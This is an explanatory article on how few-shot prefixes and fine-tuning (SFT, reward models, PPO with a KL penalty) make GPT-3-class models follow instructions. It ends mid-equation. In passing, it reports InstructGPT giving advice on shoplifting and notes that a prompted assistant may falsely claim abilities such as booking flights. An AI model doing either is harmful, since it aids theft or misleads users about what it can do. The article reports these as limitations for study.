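# Few-shot prompting and fine-tuning as ways to make GPT-3-class models follow instructions

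## What does a base model do when it is given an instruction?

A large language model is a program that takes in text as a string of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. Developers pretrain the model by running it over an enormous body of text, much of it web pages, and adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the token that actually came next more probable. A base model has had this training but no further training to follow instructions. When someone types in a text, called the prompt, the model adds one token at a time, so everything it outputs is a continuation of the prompt.

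This makes a base model awkward to instruct. A user who types an instruction wants an answer, but the model may extend the text instead, for instance with a second instruction. Researchers have tried two remedies. One changes only the prompt, by wording the instruction carefully or adding worked examples, so that the answer the user wants becomes the natural continuation. The other changes the model by fine-tuning, which is further training on a much smaller dataset, in this case human-written answers and human judgements of answers. The two remedies differ a good deal in cost and in how close the answers come to what the user meant.

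OpenAI's GPT-3 made the problem familiar. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, described it as having 175 billion parameters, ten times more than any earlier non-sparse model. "GPT-3-class" covers GPT-3 and the large models of 2020 to 2022 that resemble it, such as DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla and Google's LaMDA. All of these are now historical. According to the company's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), fine-tuned versions of GPT-3 called InstructGPT became the default models for OpenAI's paying customers as early as January 2022. Barolo's *From Tokens to Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers who use language models, still lists the distinction between base and fine-tuned models among the things they should understand before relying on a model.

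### Predicting the next token

For a text of tokens $x_1, \dots, x_n$, a language model's probability for the whole text is a product of its step-by-step predictions:

$$p(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Pretraining minimises the sum of $-\log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$ over the training text. Each term is near zero when the model gives the true next token a probability close to 1, and it grows without limit as that probability falls towards 0. The formula does not distinguish requests from replies, so an instruction is just part of the context for predicting the next token.

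*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022), the paper that introduced InstructGPT, notes that "predicting the next token on a webpage from the internet" is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. On the web, a sentence like "Write a short story about a frog" is sometimes followed by a story, but it may equally appear in a list of exercises for a writing class, where the next line is another exercise. A model that has fitted the web well should give both continuations non-negligible probability, so an unhelpful continuation need not be a bad prediction. This is also why increasing a model's size is not an obvious solution, and the paper begins by observing that a bigger model is not in itself better at following a user's intent.

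In an example OpenAI often used at the time, a user asks GPT-3 to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old. Fortune (2022) reported that the model might well start writing similar phrases instead. Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, told Axios that predicting the next word is "very different than safely and effectively doing a task" for a user (*An AI to follow instructions*, 2022).

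The model usually draws each token at random in proportion to its probability, rather than always choosing the most likely one, so the same prompt can produce an answer on one run and another exercise on the next. The temperature setting controls how strongly the draw favours likely tokens. For the samples below, Ouyang and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7 for GPT-3 and 1 for InstructGPT, because GPT-3 does badly at high temperatures.

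### What GPT-3 wrote

In one sample from the InstructGPT paper, the prompt is a request, in French, for a short story in French about a frog that travels through time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 responds with three more writing assignments instead of a story. They are for stories about a child who wants to know all about the games of the gods and ends up inside one of their tales, a young man's adventure in a distant age, and a schoolchild whose imaginary friend lets him travel in time. The response keeps the prompt's language, imperative mood and themes, and would be a good continuation of a page of writing exercises. Given the same prompt, InstructGPT writes the story, although the frog crosses the Roman forum before it reaches Greece.

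The second prompt is a short Python function that computes binomial coefficients (the number of ways to choose *r* things from *n*), followed by a question about the purpose of its list C. GPT-3 produces four multiple-choice options, lettered A to D, without picking one: to store the value of C[0], of C[1], of C[i], or of C[i - 1]. The output again resembles a familiar kind of document, here a programming exam. None of the options is right. The list holds a row of Pascal's triangle, which the function updates in place until C[r] is the desired coefficient. InstructGPT answers in full sentences that C stores values of the binomial coefficient as the function loops, which Ouyang and colleagues call not quite correct.

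The two samples are limited evidence. Ouyang and colleagues chose the prompts to illustrate a point, although they did not select among the outputs, and they gave GPT-3 no helping text before the instruction. They also report that GPT-3 answers the list-C question about half the time, which is more informative than either sample. This suggests that GPT-3 can often produce an answer, but that the kind of document it continues varies from run to run. OpenAI similarly argues that fine-tuning "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had, because the extra training used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining and so could not have taught the model much that was new. This is an inference from the size of the training run, not a direct test, but the list-C result is consistent with it.

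A slightly less selective set comes from the paper's appendix, where the researchers took five prompts out of fifteen to show a range of tasks. On three of them GPT-3 just carries on:

- After a definition of "serendipity" and the instruction to use the word in a sentence, it adds three more definitions, each with the same instruction after it.
- Where the prompt asks for a shopping list from a recipe, it supplies the recipe's next step (bake, uncovered, at 350°).
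- Where the prompt asks for two bullet points of evidence from a news passage, it writes more news.

On the other two prompts, GPT-3 does respond to the question, though five prompts are far too few to estimate a failure rate. One of the two contains an obituary of Ruth Bader Ginsburg and ends with three numbered questions. GPT-3 returns three numbered answers, the first of which contradicts the obituary. The prompt's ending probably helped, because numbered answers usually follow numbered questions. In a further sample, the prompt shows some code and ends with the word "Description:", and GPT-3 describes the code.

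### Instruction prompts, few-shot prompts and prefixes

A user can try to steer a base model's continuation by choosing the form of the prompt. The simplest form is an instruction prompt, which states the task in words and gives no solved examples, such as "Write a story about a wise frog." Brown and colleagues call this the zero-shot setting. Their example, which *The Prompt Report* (2024) reproduces, is the line "Translate English to French:" with "cheese =>" beneath it. The arrow gives the base model some help by marking where the French word should go. Brown and colleagues concede that an instruction alone can be "unfairly hard" even for people. For example, someone asked to make a table of world records for the 200m dash may not know what format to use or what to include.

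A few-shot prompt shows several solved examples of one task and then a new case to solve. For sorting tweets by mood it might look like this:

```
Tweet: My train was late again.
Sentiment: negative

Tweet: The baby slept all night!
Sentiment: positive

Tweet: They cancelled my favourite show.
Sentiment:
```

*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes learning of this sort as a form of pattern completion. The description fits a base model, since after two labelled tweets and an empty label, almost the only plausible next token is a label. Brown and colleagues typically used 10 to 100 examples, as many as would fit in GPT-3's context window of 2,048 tokens, the most text it can take into account at once. The examples do not change the model's parameters. On TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with no examples (zero-shot), 68.0% with one (one-shot)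 and 71.2% with several (few-shot). A bare instruction can therefore be quite useful on a base model when the task is a quiz question with a short answer, but the frog story is a more open request.

A few-shot prefix is a fixed text of sample instructions with good answers, placed before any user's instruction. It might show the instruction "Name three African rivers" with the answer "The Nile, the Congo and the Niger", then a request to make a rude sentence polite, with the polite version. Whereas a few-shot prompt demonstrates one task, such as labelling tweets, a prefix demonstrates how to answer instructions in general, so the same text can serve every user. It does this by making the whole prompt resemble a document in which answers follow instructions. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) used a long prefix for Anthropic's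 models, made up of 14 fictional conversations between a person and an assistant and totalling 4,600 words. It fitted in those models' window of 8,192 tokens but would not have fitted in GPT-3's smaller one.

The literature uses these terms less precisely. When Ouyang and colleagues report results for "few-shot" GPT-3 on customers' prompts, they mean GPT-3 with a prefix rather than with examples of the task at hand.

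### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning takes two main forms. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model further on prompts paired with answers to imitate. Preference-based fine-tuning trains it further on judgements of which of several answers is better. OpenAI used one form of preference-based fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), for InstructGPT.

A base model that has gone through either or both stages is called an aligned model, which describes its training and does not mean that it is safe. When asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, InstructGPT offered advice. GPT-3 listed similar questions instead, which failed to follow the instruction but was less harmful.

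Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) contains one possible standard for success, which is that a truly helpful model should do as well from an instruction alone as an unaligned model does with examples. By that standard, fine-tuning succeeds when the user no longer needs to supply examples.

### Usefulness and faithfulness to intent

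Comparing the remedies requires a definition of a good answer. Askell and colleagues proposed calling an AI system aligned if it is "helpful, honest, and harmless", and Ouyang and colleagues adopted this definition. They take it to mean that a model should help users solve their task, should not fabricate information or mislead, and should not cause physical, psychological or social harm. They also distinguish users' explicit intentions, such as having an instruction followed, from implicit ones, such as being told the truth.

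Two criteria for judging answers follow from this account. Usefulness is how much an answer helps the user complete the task. Researchers mostly measure it by preference rate, which is how often judges prefer one model's answer to another's for the same prompt. Faithfulness to intent is how well an answer does what the user meant, including stated limits ("Write your answer in 2 paragraphs or less") and unstated expectations, such as that the answer will not contain invented facts.

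The two often agree, but not always. In the shopping list example, InstructGPT first repeats the baking step and then gives a list that includes eight zucchini and a pound of ground beef, amounts that appear nowhere in the recipe. A cook might well prefer this to GPT-3's output and still buy the wrong quantities.

Faithfulness also involves more than obeying commands. Ouyang and colleagues hold that a helpful model should infer what the user wants from a few-shot prompt, or from a pattern such as "Q: ... A:", as well as from a plain instruction. In their guidance for labelers, the contractors who wrote and judged answers, they give the example of a user who wants a story about a frog. The user may ask for one, supply examples, or just type "There once was a wise frog named Julius". In the last case the faithful response is to continue the text, which a base model does anyway, whereas a model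 that treated every prompt as a command would get it wrong. Labelers were also told to favour answers to the question the user meant to ask, even if it was worded wrongly, and to mark down unwarranted additions. For example, a polite reply to an email should not say that the sender can't make it this time if nobody has said so.

Neither standard is easy to measure. The labelers had not written the prompts, so they had to guess at intent from the text alone. They marked the intent as unclear in 7.9% of the test prompts and agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Honesty in the strict sense would require comparing a model's output with its beliefs, which nobody could inspect, so Ouyang and colleagues measured truthfulness instead. Their preference rate also reflects more than usefulness, because in the final evaluations they told labelers that truthfulness and harmlessness matter more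 than helpfulness for most tasks. A helpful answer that contained a false claim could therefore lose to a less helpful answer that didn't.

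## How does a few-shot prefix make a base model follow instructions?

When software puts a few-shot prefix $C$ before a user's instruction $x$, the base model samples its answer $y$ from $p(y \mid C, x)$ instead of $p(y \mid x)$. The model's parameters stay the same, and the prefix works by changing the kind of document the model appears to be continuing.

To see how strong the effect could be, suppose that every text belongs to some kind of document $d$, such as a list of writing exercises or a list of questions with answers. Then

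$$p(y \mid C, x) = \sum_{d} p(y \mid d, C, x)\, p(d \mid C, x)$$

and the prefix acts mainly on the last factor, the probability of each kind of document. To take invented numbers, let a bare instruction be equally likely to come from either kind of list, and let each solved example be ten times as probable in the list with answers. Three examples then raise the odds from 1:1 to 1,000:1. A real model need not contain anything like a table of document types, so the sum is only a way of reasoning about its outputs. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, cite theoretical work by Xie and colleagues that formalises the effect of examples in a similar way, as Bayesian inference about a hidden concept.

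Putting a text in the prompt has a different effect from training on it. Askell and colleagues illustrate this with the list of numbers from 1 to 63. A model with the list in its prompt gives 64 a very high probability as the next number. A model fine-tuned on the list does not predict 64 at first, though it begins to follow the counting pattern if someone continues the sequence. A prefix affects only the text that comes after it, so the software must include it with every instruction.

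### A prefix with three examples

Here is a small prefix, followed by the moon-landing request:

```
Task: Name three African rivers.
Answer: The Nile, the Congo and the Niger.

Task: Make this polite: "Send me the file now."
Answer: Could you send me the file when you have a moment?

Task: Say why bread rises.
Answer: Yeast gives off gas, which makes bubbles in the dough.

Task: Explain the moon landing to a six-year-old.
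Answer:
```

Without the prefix, a base model may well continue with another instruction, such as "Explain gravity to a six-year-old". With the prefix, that continuation becomes unlikely because the label "Answer:" has already appeared three times, each time followed by a direct reply. Tokens that could open an explanation ("A long time ago", "Some people") should therefore gain most of the probability.

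The examples also shape the answer in ways the user may not want. All three replies are a single short sentence, so the explanation will probably be short too. A developer who wanted paragraphs would do better to put paragraphs in the prefix. After the answer, the most likely continuation is a blank line and another "Task:". Unless the software cuts the output off there, the model will make up a task and answer it. Anthropic's software stopped at the label that opens the human's next turn. Askell and colleagues did not test unprompted models with human judges, because those models would rarely keep to the dialogue format or produce that label.

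The prefix contains nothing about the Moon, so any correct facts in the answer come from pretraining. The examples do little to prevent invented details, because a made-up fact can fit the pattern as well as a true one.

### What examples did for GPT-3

Brown and colleagues measured how GPT-3's accuracy changed as they added examples. They used few-shot prompts for single tasks, so their results bear on general-purpose prefixes only indirectly. For the 175-billion-parameter model, four of the datasets came out as follows:

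| Dataset | Task | No examples | One example | Several examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | Supply the last word of a passage | 76.2% | 72.5% | 86.4% |
| WebQuestions | Answer factual questions from memory | 14.4% | 25.3% | 41.5% |
| Natural Questions | Answer factual questions from memory | 14.6% | 23.0% | 29.9% |
| HellaSwag | Pick the best ending to a story or set of instructions | 78.9% | 78.1% | 79.3% |

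The LAMBADA benchmark shows the mechanism most clearly. The right answer is always the last word of a sentence, but a base model given only the passage has no indication of this and assigns some probability to longer continuations. Brown and colleagues rewrote the passages as fill-in-the-blank examples, each followed by an arrow and the missing word. Several such examples raised accuracy by ten points. A single example lowered it, which they suggest is because the models need more than one to recognise the pattern. The few-shot format cut the smallest model's performance by almost 20%, and on most tasks the gap between zero-shot and few-shot results grew with model size.

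On WebQuestions, examples nearly tripled GPT-3's score, bringing it close to the 44.7% of a fine-tuned model with special pretraining for question answering. Brown and colleagues suspect that the questions, or the style of their answers, were unfamiliar to GPT-3. Examples hardly changed the score on HellaSwag, possibly because that test compares the probabilities of fixed endings, so the model cannot get the format wrong.

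### Do examples teach a task or identify it?

Brown and colleagues called the process in-context learning but took no position on whether GPT-3 learns a new task from the examples or recognises one from its training. If the examples only identify a task, a prefix can bring out abilities the base model already has but cannot add any.

Reynolds and McDonell (2021) argued in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* that few-shot examples help the model recognize a task it already learned in pretraining. A handful of sentence pairs is too little to teach a language, so when GPT-3 translates from French, its vocabulary and grammar must come mainly from pretraining. The examples can do little more than indicate that the task is translation.

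They tested this with French-to-English translation, scored by BLEU, a measure of overlap with human reference translations. On what they took to be the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3, the original paper's format scored 18.7 with no examples and 27.9 with ten. A plainer layout, with "French:" before the source sentence and "English:" before the space for the translation, scored 33.3 with no examples and 33.4 with ten. So once the layout made the task clear, ten examples added almost nothing. A single example lowered the score to 27.6, because GPT-3 tended to treat the example and the new sentence as parts of one narrative.

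This evidence is thin because it comes from one task and two models. On the smaller model, the plain layout with no examples scored 23.5, below the 25.1 of the original format with ten examples. Brown and colleagues had also published a score of 38.3 for the 13-billion-parameter model with 64 examples. Reynolds and McDonell could not repeat that test because of limits on OpenAI's interface.

Min and colleagues ran a much broader test. They prompted six language models, ranging from 774 million parameters to the base version of GPT-3, with sixteen examples of a classification or multiple-choice task. Then they replaced the correct labels in the examples with random ones. Scores fell by only 0 to 5 points, with an average of 2.6 for classification and 1.7 for multiple choice. They should have fallen much further if the models were learning the task from the pairing of inputs and labels. The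 test covered 26 datasets, but Min and colleagues could afford to run GPT-3 on only six.

Other changes did more damage:

- Swapping the example inputs for unrelated sentences from another corpus cost 3 to 16 points in most set-ups.
- Swapping the labels for random English words cost 5 to 16 points when the model had to predict a label from an input. It cost at most 2 points when the researchers ran the model the other way round, predicting the input from each possible label.
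- Even random words worked better than leaving the labels out, which suggests that the layout of input followed by label is useful in itself.

On these tasks, then, examples mainly show the model what the inputs look like, which answers are possible and how to format the two together. Correct labels still help to some extent. GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, lost nearly 10% on classification when every label was wrong. The datasets also cover familiar tasks, such as sentiment analysis and paraphrase detection, which a model could have learned in pretraining. It could not have learned an invented rule that way, such as labelling a sentence "blue" whenever it mentions an animal, so with random labels it would presumably fail.

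Most instructions given to a prefixed model are everyday ones, so the prefix probably works mainly by helping the model recognize the task. If so, the sample answers need to show the right kind of reply, and their relevance to the user's topic matters less. Min and colleagues did not test free-form answers, though, so filling a prefix with wrong answers would be rash.

### How OpenAI chose its prefix

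OpenAI wanted to compare InstructGPT with something better than GPT-3 without a prefix. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* describes in a footnote how two of its authors competed to find the best prefix. Each spent an hour working with GPT-3 and came up with two. OpenAI then scored GPT-3's answers to a validation set of prompts using its reward model, which was trained on labelers' rankings to predict which answers people prefer. The prefix with the highest score won.

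This baseline was respectable, though labelers still preferred InstructGPT. The final evaluation measured labeler preference, and the competition used nearly the same standard, which favours the winning prefix. Reward models of this kind correctly predicted the preferences of labelers whose choices they hadn't been trained on 69.6% of the time, not far below the rate at which labelers agreed with one another. Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples each from FLAN and T0, two collections of public language tasks with instructions. On customers' prompts, those models did about as well as GPT-3 with the prefix, which took two hours of work.

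A longer search would probably have found a better prefix. Four candidates are very few when small changes to a prompt can matter so much, and the same text had to serve a customer who wanted a summary and one who wanted a poem. Comparisons with this prefix therefore show what fine-tuning adds to an hour or two of competent prompt-writing, and they may overstate fine-tuning's advantage over the best possible prompt.

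### Anthropic's fourteen conversations

Anthropic's prefix was much longer than a few sample answers. It contained fourteen conversations that two researchers wrote in an ad hoc way before any of the tests existed. The assistant in them is always polite, helpful and accurate, but the conversations never show it refusing a dangerous request or resisting manipulation. Askell and colleagues tried the prefix on models from 13 million to 52 billion parameters.

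For the alignment tests, the researchers wrote about 200 comparisons, some fifty each for helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness and a miscellaneous category. Each offers a better and a worse response $a$ to a query $q$, and the model "chooses" the response with the higher value of

$$\log \frac{P(a \mid q)}{P(a)}$$

which measures how much the query raises the probability of the response. This is useful when the responses differ greatly in length. The prompt raised accuracy and also made it improve faster with model size. The gains extended to harmlessness, which the conversations never demonstrate directly. The prompt's two authors also helped write the comparisons, however, so the tests may favour the sort of answer that the prompt displays. Askell and colleagues themselves call the effect modest relative to the overall goal of alignment.

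The toxicity test used 1,000 sentence openings, half of them already toxic, and an automatic detector that scored the models' continuations. Toxicity rose steadily with model size when the models had no prompt. It was lower with the prompt, and for toxic openings the reduction grew with size and became marked at around 12 billion parameters. But only the prompted models were asked to complete the sentence in a non-toxic way, so the reduction can't be attributed entirely to the fourteen conversations in the prompt.

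In two capability tests that involved writing Python functions, the prompt made small models worse and the 13- and 52-billion-parameter models noticeably better. Here too the prompted version had some extra help, a line in which the assistant claims to have tested the function and found it correct. On LAMBADA, the prompt slightly lowered performance at every size, but changes in the dataset's formatting had a much bigger effect.

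Contractors who chatted with the models seemed to prefer the full prompt to a shorter version with one conversation. Askell and colleagues still expected prompting to have limits as a way to align models. A model that imitates a humble, honest-sounding assistant may imply that it can book a flight when it can't, because nothing in the prompt ties the assistant's claims to what the model can do.

### Order, label balance and wording

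Few-shot prompts turned out to be fragile. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) tested GPT-3 on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences to label as positive or negative, where guessing gives 50% accuracy. With the 2.7-billion-parameter model and four examples in the prompt, changing only the order of the examples could move accuracy from 54.3% to 93.4%. In a prompt with two examples, accuracy was 88.5% when the negative review came first and 51.3% when it came second.

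They traced much of this to three biases. GPT-3 favours labels that are frequent in the prompt, labels near the end of the prompt, and words that are common in pretraining text. After three positive examples and a final negative one, the model labelled nearly 90% of new reviews negative, so position outweighed frequency. In a test of factual recall with four examples, 50.2% of the model's answers repeated an answer from the prompt, when only 24.7% should have. In a dataset where the categories "book" and "artist" are equally frequent, GPT-3 chose "book", the more common word, eleven times as often.

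Wording and layout mattered too. Zhao and colleagues wrote fifteen formats for the film-review task, including question-and-answer templates and imitation web pages. Some formats did better than others on average, but all were sensitive to the choice of examples.

A larger model does not reliably make accuracy less sensitive to the choice of examples. With four examples, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 averaged 93.6% on SST-2, with a standard deviation of 3.3 points across sets of examples. The 2.7-billion-parameter model averaged 59.1%, with a deviation of 10.2 points. But on CB, which tests whether one statement follows from another, the largest model averaged only 45.2%, with a deviation of 19.4 points. Adding examples did not reliably reduce the variance either, and it remained high with sixteen.

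*Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them* (Lu, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) also found that the order of the examples could make the difference between near-best accuracy and guessing, in models of every size tested. An order that worked well for one model did not carry over to another, so a developer cannot simply look up a good one. *Order Matters* (2025) still found that order had a significant effect and that universally good orders were hard to identify.

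All these figures come from tasks with short, checkable answers. A general prefix has no labels to balance, but similar biases could well affect it. If the prefix ends with a one-line joke, for instance, a serious question may get a reply that is too short or too silly.

### Calibration and rewording

Zhao and colleagues noticed that the biases mostly shift all of a model's scores in one direction. With one film-review prompt, GPT-3 labelled far too many reviews positive, but raising the threshold for "positive" from 50% to 68% would have given 94% accuracy. The model was separating positive reviews from negative ones quite well, but with the wrong cut-off.

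Their repair, contextual calibration, estimates the shift without any extra labelled data. It puts a meaningless input such as "N/A" where the test review would go and records the probability $p^{\text{cf}}_k$ that the model gives to each label $k$. For a real review with label probabilities $p_k$, it then picks

$$\hat{k} = \arg\max_k \; \frac{p_k}{p^{\text{cf}}_k}$$

In one of their prompts, the model rated "N/A" 61.8% positive and so 38.2% negative. Suppose a real review gets 60% positive and 40% negative. Dividing these by the "N/A" probabilities gives 0.60/0.618 ≈ 0.97 for positive and 0.40/0.382 ≈ 1.05 for negative, so the calibrated answer is negative.

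For the largest GPT-3 with four examples, calibration raised average accuracy on AGNews, a news-topic dataset, from 61.0% to 85.9% and cut the standard deviation from 10.9 points to 1.3. It added less than a point on SST-2, where the model already did well, and nothing on factual recall. *Yuan 1.0* (2021) describes a similar correction for a Chinese-language model with 245 billion parameters. Examples improved that model's accuracy on most tasks but lowered it almost to chance on one.

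To choose the order of the examples, Lu and colleagues had the model generate artificial test cases, tried different orders on them, and picked promising orders by entropy, a measure of how evenly predictions spread over the possible labels. Neither this method nor calibration helps much with open-ended requests, such as one for a story about a frog. Calibration needs a short list of possible answers, and for free text Zhao and colleagues adjusted only the first token, reasoning that it largely determined the rest in their tasks.

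Rewording the instruction is more widely applicable. *Reframing Instructional Prompts to GPTk's Language* (2021) is based on the hypothesis that some failures are due to complicated phrasing rather than hard tasks. Reworded instructions worked considerably better than the originals across a range of model sizes, in prompts that also contained examples.

Reynolds and McDonell consider the prompt "Translate French to English:" followed by a French sentence. The most common failure is that the model writes a second French sentence. It helps to add a line break after the first sentence, put quotation marks around it, or write "Translate this French sentence", which implies that there is only one. The most reliable prompt is one where only a translation could reasonably come next, such as the layout with "French:" and "English:". In general, they advise writing prompts that rule out the unwanted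 continuations as well as allowing the wanted one.

That takes time, and each kind of task requires starting over. Reynolds and McDonell found that general-purpose prompts often work much worse than prompts written for a particular task, which is a problem for a prefix that has to serve every user.

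## How does fine-tuning make a model follow instructions?

Fine-tuning changes the model's parameters, so the model usually answers an instruction without the prefix of examples that few-shot prompting needs in every request.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* describes how OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 to follow instructions. Labelers wrote answers for the model to imitate, then ranked answers that models had written. OpenAI trained a reward model on these rankings and used reinforcement learning to make the fine-tuned model's answers score higher on it. Researchers had already used the same procedure for narrower tasks, such as summarising text, but OpenAI used it to train InstructGPT to handle whatever requests customers typed.

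### Where the prompts came from

At first, OpenAI had too few instructions to train on. GPT-3's users seldom typed plain requests because they had learned to write prompts for a base model, such as "Baby name ideas for a boy: 1. Alfred 2. Theo 3." OpenAI therefore asked its labelers, a team of about 40 who had passed a screening test, to write prompts. Some were arbitrary tasks, some matched uses that people had described when applying for access to GPT-3, and some included several solved examples.

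OpenAI trained a first model on this material and released it in beta in early 2021. OpenAI could then collect the instructions that customers typed into its Playground, a web page for trying out models. It notified customers there that their prompts might become training data. It took at most about 200 prompts from each customer and removed near-duplicates and personal information. No customer's prompts appeared in both the training and the test data.

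The three training sets came out as follows:

| Training step | Prompts from labelers | Prompts from customers | Total | What labelers added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 11,295 | 1,430 | 12,725 | A written answer |
| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | 33,207 | A ranking of 4 to 9 answers |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 | 31,144 | Nothing |

Open-ended generation made up 45.6% of customers' prompts in the reward-model data, followed by general questions (12.4%) and brainstorming (11.2%). Classification, a standard task in the few-shot experiments, made up 3.5%.

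### Supervised fine-tuning

SFT applies the objective of pretraining to different text. For a prompt $x$ and a labeler's answer $y$ of $m$ tokens, the usual loss is

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{m} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Minimising the fine-tuning loss makes the labeler's answer more probable after the prompt. If the prompt asks for a story about a frog and the labeler wrote one, the model becomes more likely to begin a story and less likely to follow the prompt with more writing exercises.

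OpenAI trained GPT-3 on the 12,725 prompts for 16 epochs, or passes through the data. The loss on held-out validation prompts began to rise after one epoch, which normally means that a model is overfitting, or memorising its training data at the expense of new cases. But Ouyang and colleagues found that further epochs still improved both the reward model's scores and human ratings. They chose the final SFT model by its reward-model score.

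They do not explain the mismatch. A plausible reason is that validation loss depends on the exact words one labeler chose. Suppose half of all good frog stories begin with "Once" and half with "A". A model that gives each opening a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69 on that token. If more training shifts the split to 90% and 10%, the average loss rises to 1.20, yet the stories that begin with "Once" are no worse than before. The loss rises because the model has become overconfident about wording, which someone reading a single answer would not notice.

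Choosing the SFT model by reward-model score also makes it depend partly on preference data, so its performance does not quite measure what demonstrations achieve alone.

### Training prompts with solved examples

For some instructions, labelers also wrote several queries with an answer to each. The instruction might be "Give the sentiment for a tweet", with tweets as the queries and "Positive" or "Negative" as the answers. OpenAI turned these into few-shot prompts like those in the GPT-3 paper. It made $K$ training examples from $K$ pairs, each with one query to answer and the other $K - 1$ pairs as context. Five labelled tweets would give five prompts, each with four labelled tweets and one to classify.

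The aligned model therefore learned to use examples as well as instructions. Ouyang and colleagues do not report how many SFT prompts contained examples, but the lengths suggest that many did. Labelers' prompts averaged 437 tokens and the answers to them 38, whereas customers' prompts averaged 153 tokens and the answers 88. Few-shot classification would produce long prompts with very short answers, but so would questions about a long passage. The 11,295 labeler prompts cover fewer distinct tasks than that number suggests, because OpenAI built several prompts from one instruction by sampling different sets of solved cases.

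Customers also included examples in their prompts. The researchers illustrated customers' prompts with realistic ones they made up, including a list of tweets with their sentiments and a dialogue with Marv, a chatbot that gives sarcastic answers. In about 18% of the SFT prompts, the user supplied the start of a text for the model to continue. Data like this did little to train the model to treat every prompt as a command.

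### The reward model

Demonstrations give a model examples of good answers but not bad ones. Rankings provide both, and comparing answers is often easier than writing them. A ranking of $K$ answers contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, which is 6 pairs for 4 answers and 36 for 9. The 33,207 prompts could therefore yield about 200,000 to 1.2 million comparisons, minus any ties.

The reward model is a language model with 6 billion parameters whose last layer OpenAI replaced, so that it outputs a single score $r_\theta(x, y)$ for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$. OpenAI used this size even for the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT, because it saved computation and because training a larger reward model could be unstable. The loss is

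$$\text{loss}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}}\, E_{(x, y_w, y_l) \sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_w) - r_\theta(x, y_l)\big)\Big]$$

Here $y_w$ is the answer the labeler ranked higher, $y_l$ is the other answer, $D$ is the set of comparisons, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$ turns the difference between two scores into a probability.

If the preferred answer scores 2 and the other scores 1, the gap of 1 gives $\sigma(1) \approx 0.73$, so the reward model predicts that a labeler would choose the preferred answer 73% of the time. The loss is $-\log 0.73 \approx 0.31$. A gap of 3 would raise the prediction to 95% and lower the loss to 0.05. If the scores of 2 and 1 were swapped, the prediction would be 27% and the loss 1.31, so training corrects wrongly ordered pairs most strongly.

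Only the differences between scores matter, so adding 5 to every score would change nothing. OpenAI set the zero point so that labelers' own demonstrations scored 0 on average.

Pairs from the same ranking overlap heavily, since each answer appears in up to eight of them. When OpenAI shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted within a single pass through the data. OpenAI fixed this by processing all the pairs for a prompt at once, which also required less computation because the model had to process each answer only once.

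The reward model's scores reflect what labelers were asked to value. Labelers put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness when producing training data, but put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The reward model therefore learned a somewhat different standard from the one labelers later applied to InstructGPT.

### Reinforcement learning with PPO

The reinforcement learning step uses prompts without human answers or rankings. For each customer prompt, the model writes an answer and the reward model scores it. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) then adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable, while limiting how far the model moves in one update. OpenAI repeated this for about 256,000 answers. Training started from a separate model, similar to the SFT model described above but trained on the demonstrations for only two epochs,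 with some pretraining text mixed in.

The model's reward for an answer has two parts:

$$R(x, y) = r_\theta(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi^{\text{RL}}_\phi(y \mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}$$

$\pi^{\text{RL}}_\phi(y \mid x)$ is the probability of the answer under the model in training, and $\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)$ is its probability under the supervised model that training started from. PPO uses the reward-model score to discourage unhelpful output directly. If the model responds to a request for a story with three more writing exercises, the score should be low, and PPO makes that response less likely. SFT can discourage such a response only indirectly, by making other responses more likely.

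The remaining part is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. The logarithm is a sum over the tokens of the answer, so each token adds to the penalty when the model in training gives it more probability than the supervised model did. The penalty guards against over-optimisation. The reward model only approximates labelers' judgement, and most of the comparisons it learned from were between answers by supervised models. If PPO moved far from such answers, it might find strange ones that score highly but that no labeler would like. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, add that the penalty keeps answers varied, because the model might otherwise settle on a single high-scoring answer.

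OpenAI set $\beta$ to 0.02. Suppose an answer has 100 tokens and the model in training gives each one twice the probability that the supervised model gave it. The logarithm of the probability ratio is about 69 and the penalty is 1.4, which more than cancels a gain of 1 in the score. For an answer of ten tokens, the penalty would be only 0.14. OpenAI also tried setting $\beta$ to 0 and to 2, but labelers rated both results poorly.

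The cycle can repeat. Labelers can rank the new model's answers, which gives data for a new reward model and another round of PPO.

### The pretraining term in PPO-ptx

PPO made the model worse on several academic benchmarks, an example of an alignment tax. OpenAI's remedy was to keep some pretraining going at the same time. The full objective, which training maximises, is

$$\begin{aligned}
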